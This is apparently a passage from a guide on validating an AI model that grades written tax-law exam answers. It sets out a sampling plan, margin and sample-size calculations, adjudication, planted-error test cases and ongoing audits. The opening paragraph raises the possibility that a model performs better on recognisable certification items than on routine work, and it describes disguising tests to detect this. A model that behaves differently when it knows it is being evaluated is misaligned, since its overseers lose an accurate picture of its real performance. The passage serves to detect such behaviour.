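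The best precaution is to make the test part of ordinary work. Test items should be new, arrive one at a time in the usual format and carry no sign that anyone will check them. Evaluators can then compare the model's accuracy on the certification set with its accuracy on routine work that experts audit later. If the model is right on 92% of certification items and 84% of comparable routine items, evaluators should withdraw the certificate, whatever caused the gap.

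### A validation plan for one grading task

Suppose a professional body marks 30,000 written answers on tax law each year as pass or fail and wants a model to replace a single examiner.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this exam, the model is right at most 5 points less often than an examiner |
| Main sample | 500 recent answers, drawn at random and not used to write the prompt |
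| Examiners | 10, who each mark 50 answers blind |
| Adjudicators | 3 senior examiners who did not mark any of the answers |
| Hard cases | 60 answers with a planted error that turns a pass into a fail, and 60 correct answers that take an unusual route |
| Audit | 100 of the answers on which the model and the examiner agree |

The body should decide all of this before it sees any results. Choosing the margin means judging how much harm the extra mistakes would do. If examiners are right 90% of the time, a margin of 5 points allows the model to make 50% more mistakes than they do. That may be acceptable if every candidate who fails can have an examiner re-mark the answer, although this won't correct wrong passes, because nobody appeals against them.

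The sample size follows from the margin. If the model and the examiners disagree on a share D of the answers and are equally accurate, an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level requires

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D / margin²

With D at 20%, this gives about 494 answers for a margin of 5 points and about 1,370 for a margin of 3.

Two adjudicators independently judge each disputed answer, with the audited agreements mixed in, and a third decides when they differ. Suppose there are 104 disputes and they side with the model in 50. The model is then 0.8 points behind the examiners, with a standard error of 2 points, and the lower limit of the one-sided interval is 4.2 points behind. If the first two adjudicators agree 80% of the time and make independent errors, each is right about 89% of the time and the majority of the three about 96%. Allowing for their mistakes moves the limit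 to about 4.5 points behind, so the model passes. If they had sided with it in only 44 disputes, it would have been 3.2 points behind, with a lower limit of 6.6 points behind, and would have failed.

The body should also set a limit on shared errors. If the adjudicators find 4 mistakes in the 100 audited agreements, there are probably about 16 among all 396. If there are many more than that, the examiners are a poor standard and the marking guide needs work before they or the model use it.

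The exam body should report results on the hard cases separately, because these cases are much more common in the test than in real exams. Examiners also mark them, which shows whether the model misses flaws that people catch. If the model misses 3 of the 60 planted errors, its true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

After approval, the body should retest the model whenever the supplier changes it or anyone changes the prompt or marking guide. Experts should mark a sample of answers to each new question before the model grades any. They should do the same for new kinds of answers, for instance if candidates are allowed to use AI. The body should also replace some of the test items every year.

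Examiners should also mark a random 1% of routine answers without seeing the model's grades, and an adjudicator should settle any disputes. To check the results every week without raising the risk of a false alarm, the body can use a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often someone looks at it. If the interval shows the model is more than 5 points behind, examiners take over marking until the model passes again. An audit of 300 answers a year has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it would catch a sudden collapse but could miss a slow decline. The body should therefore audit a larger share, perhaps 5%, in the weeks after any change.
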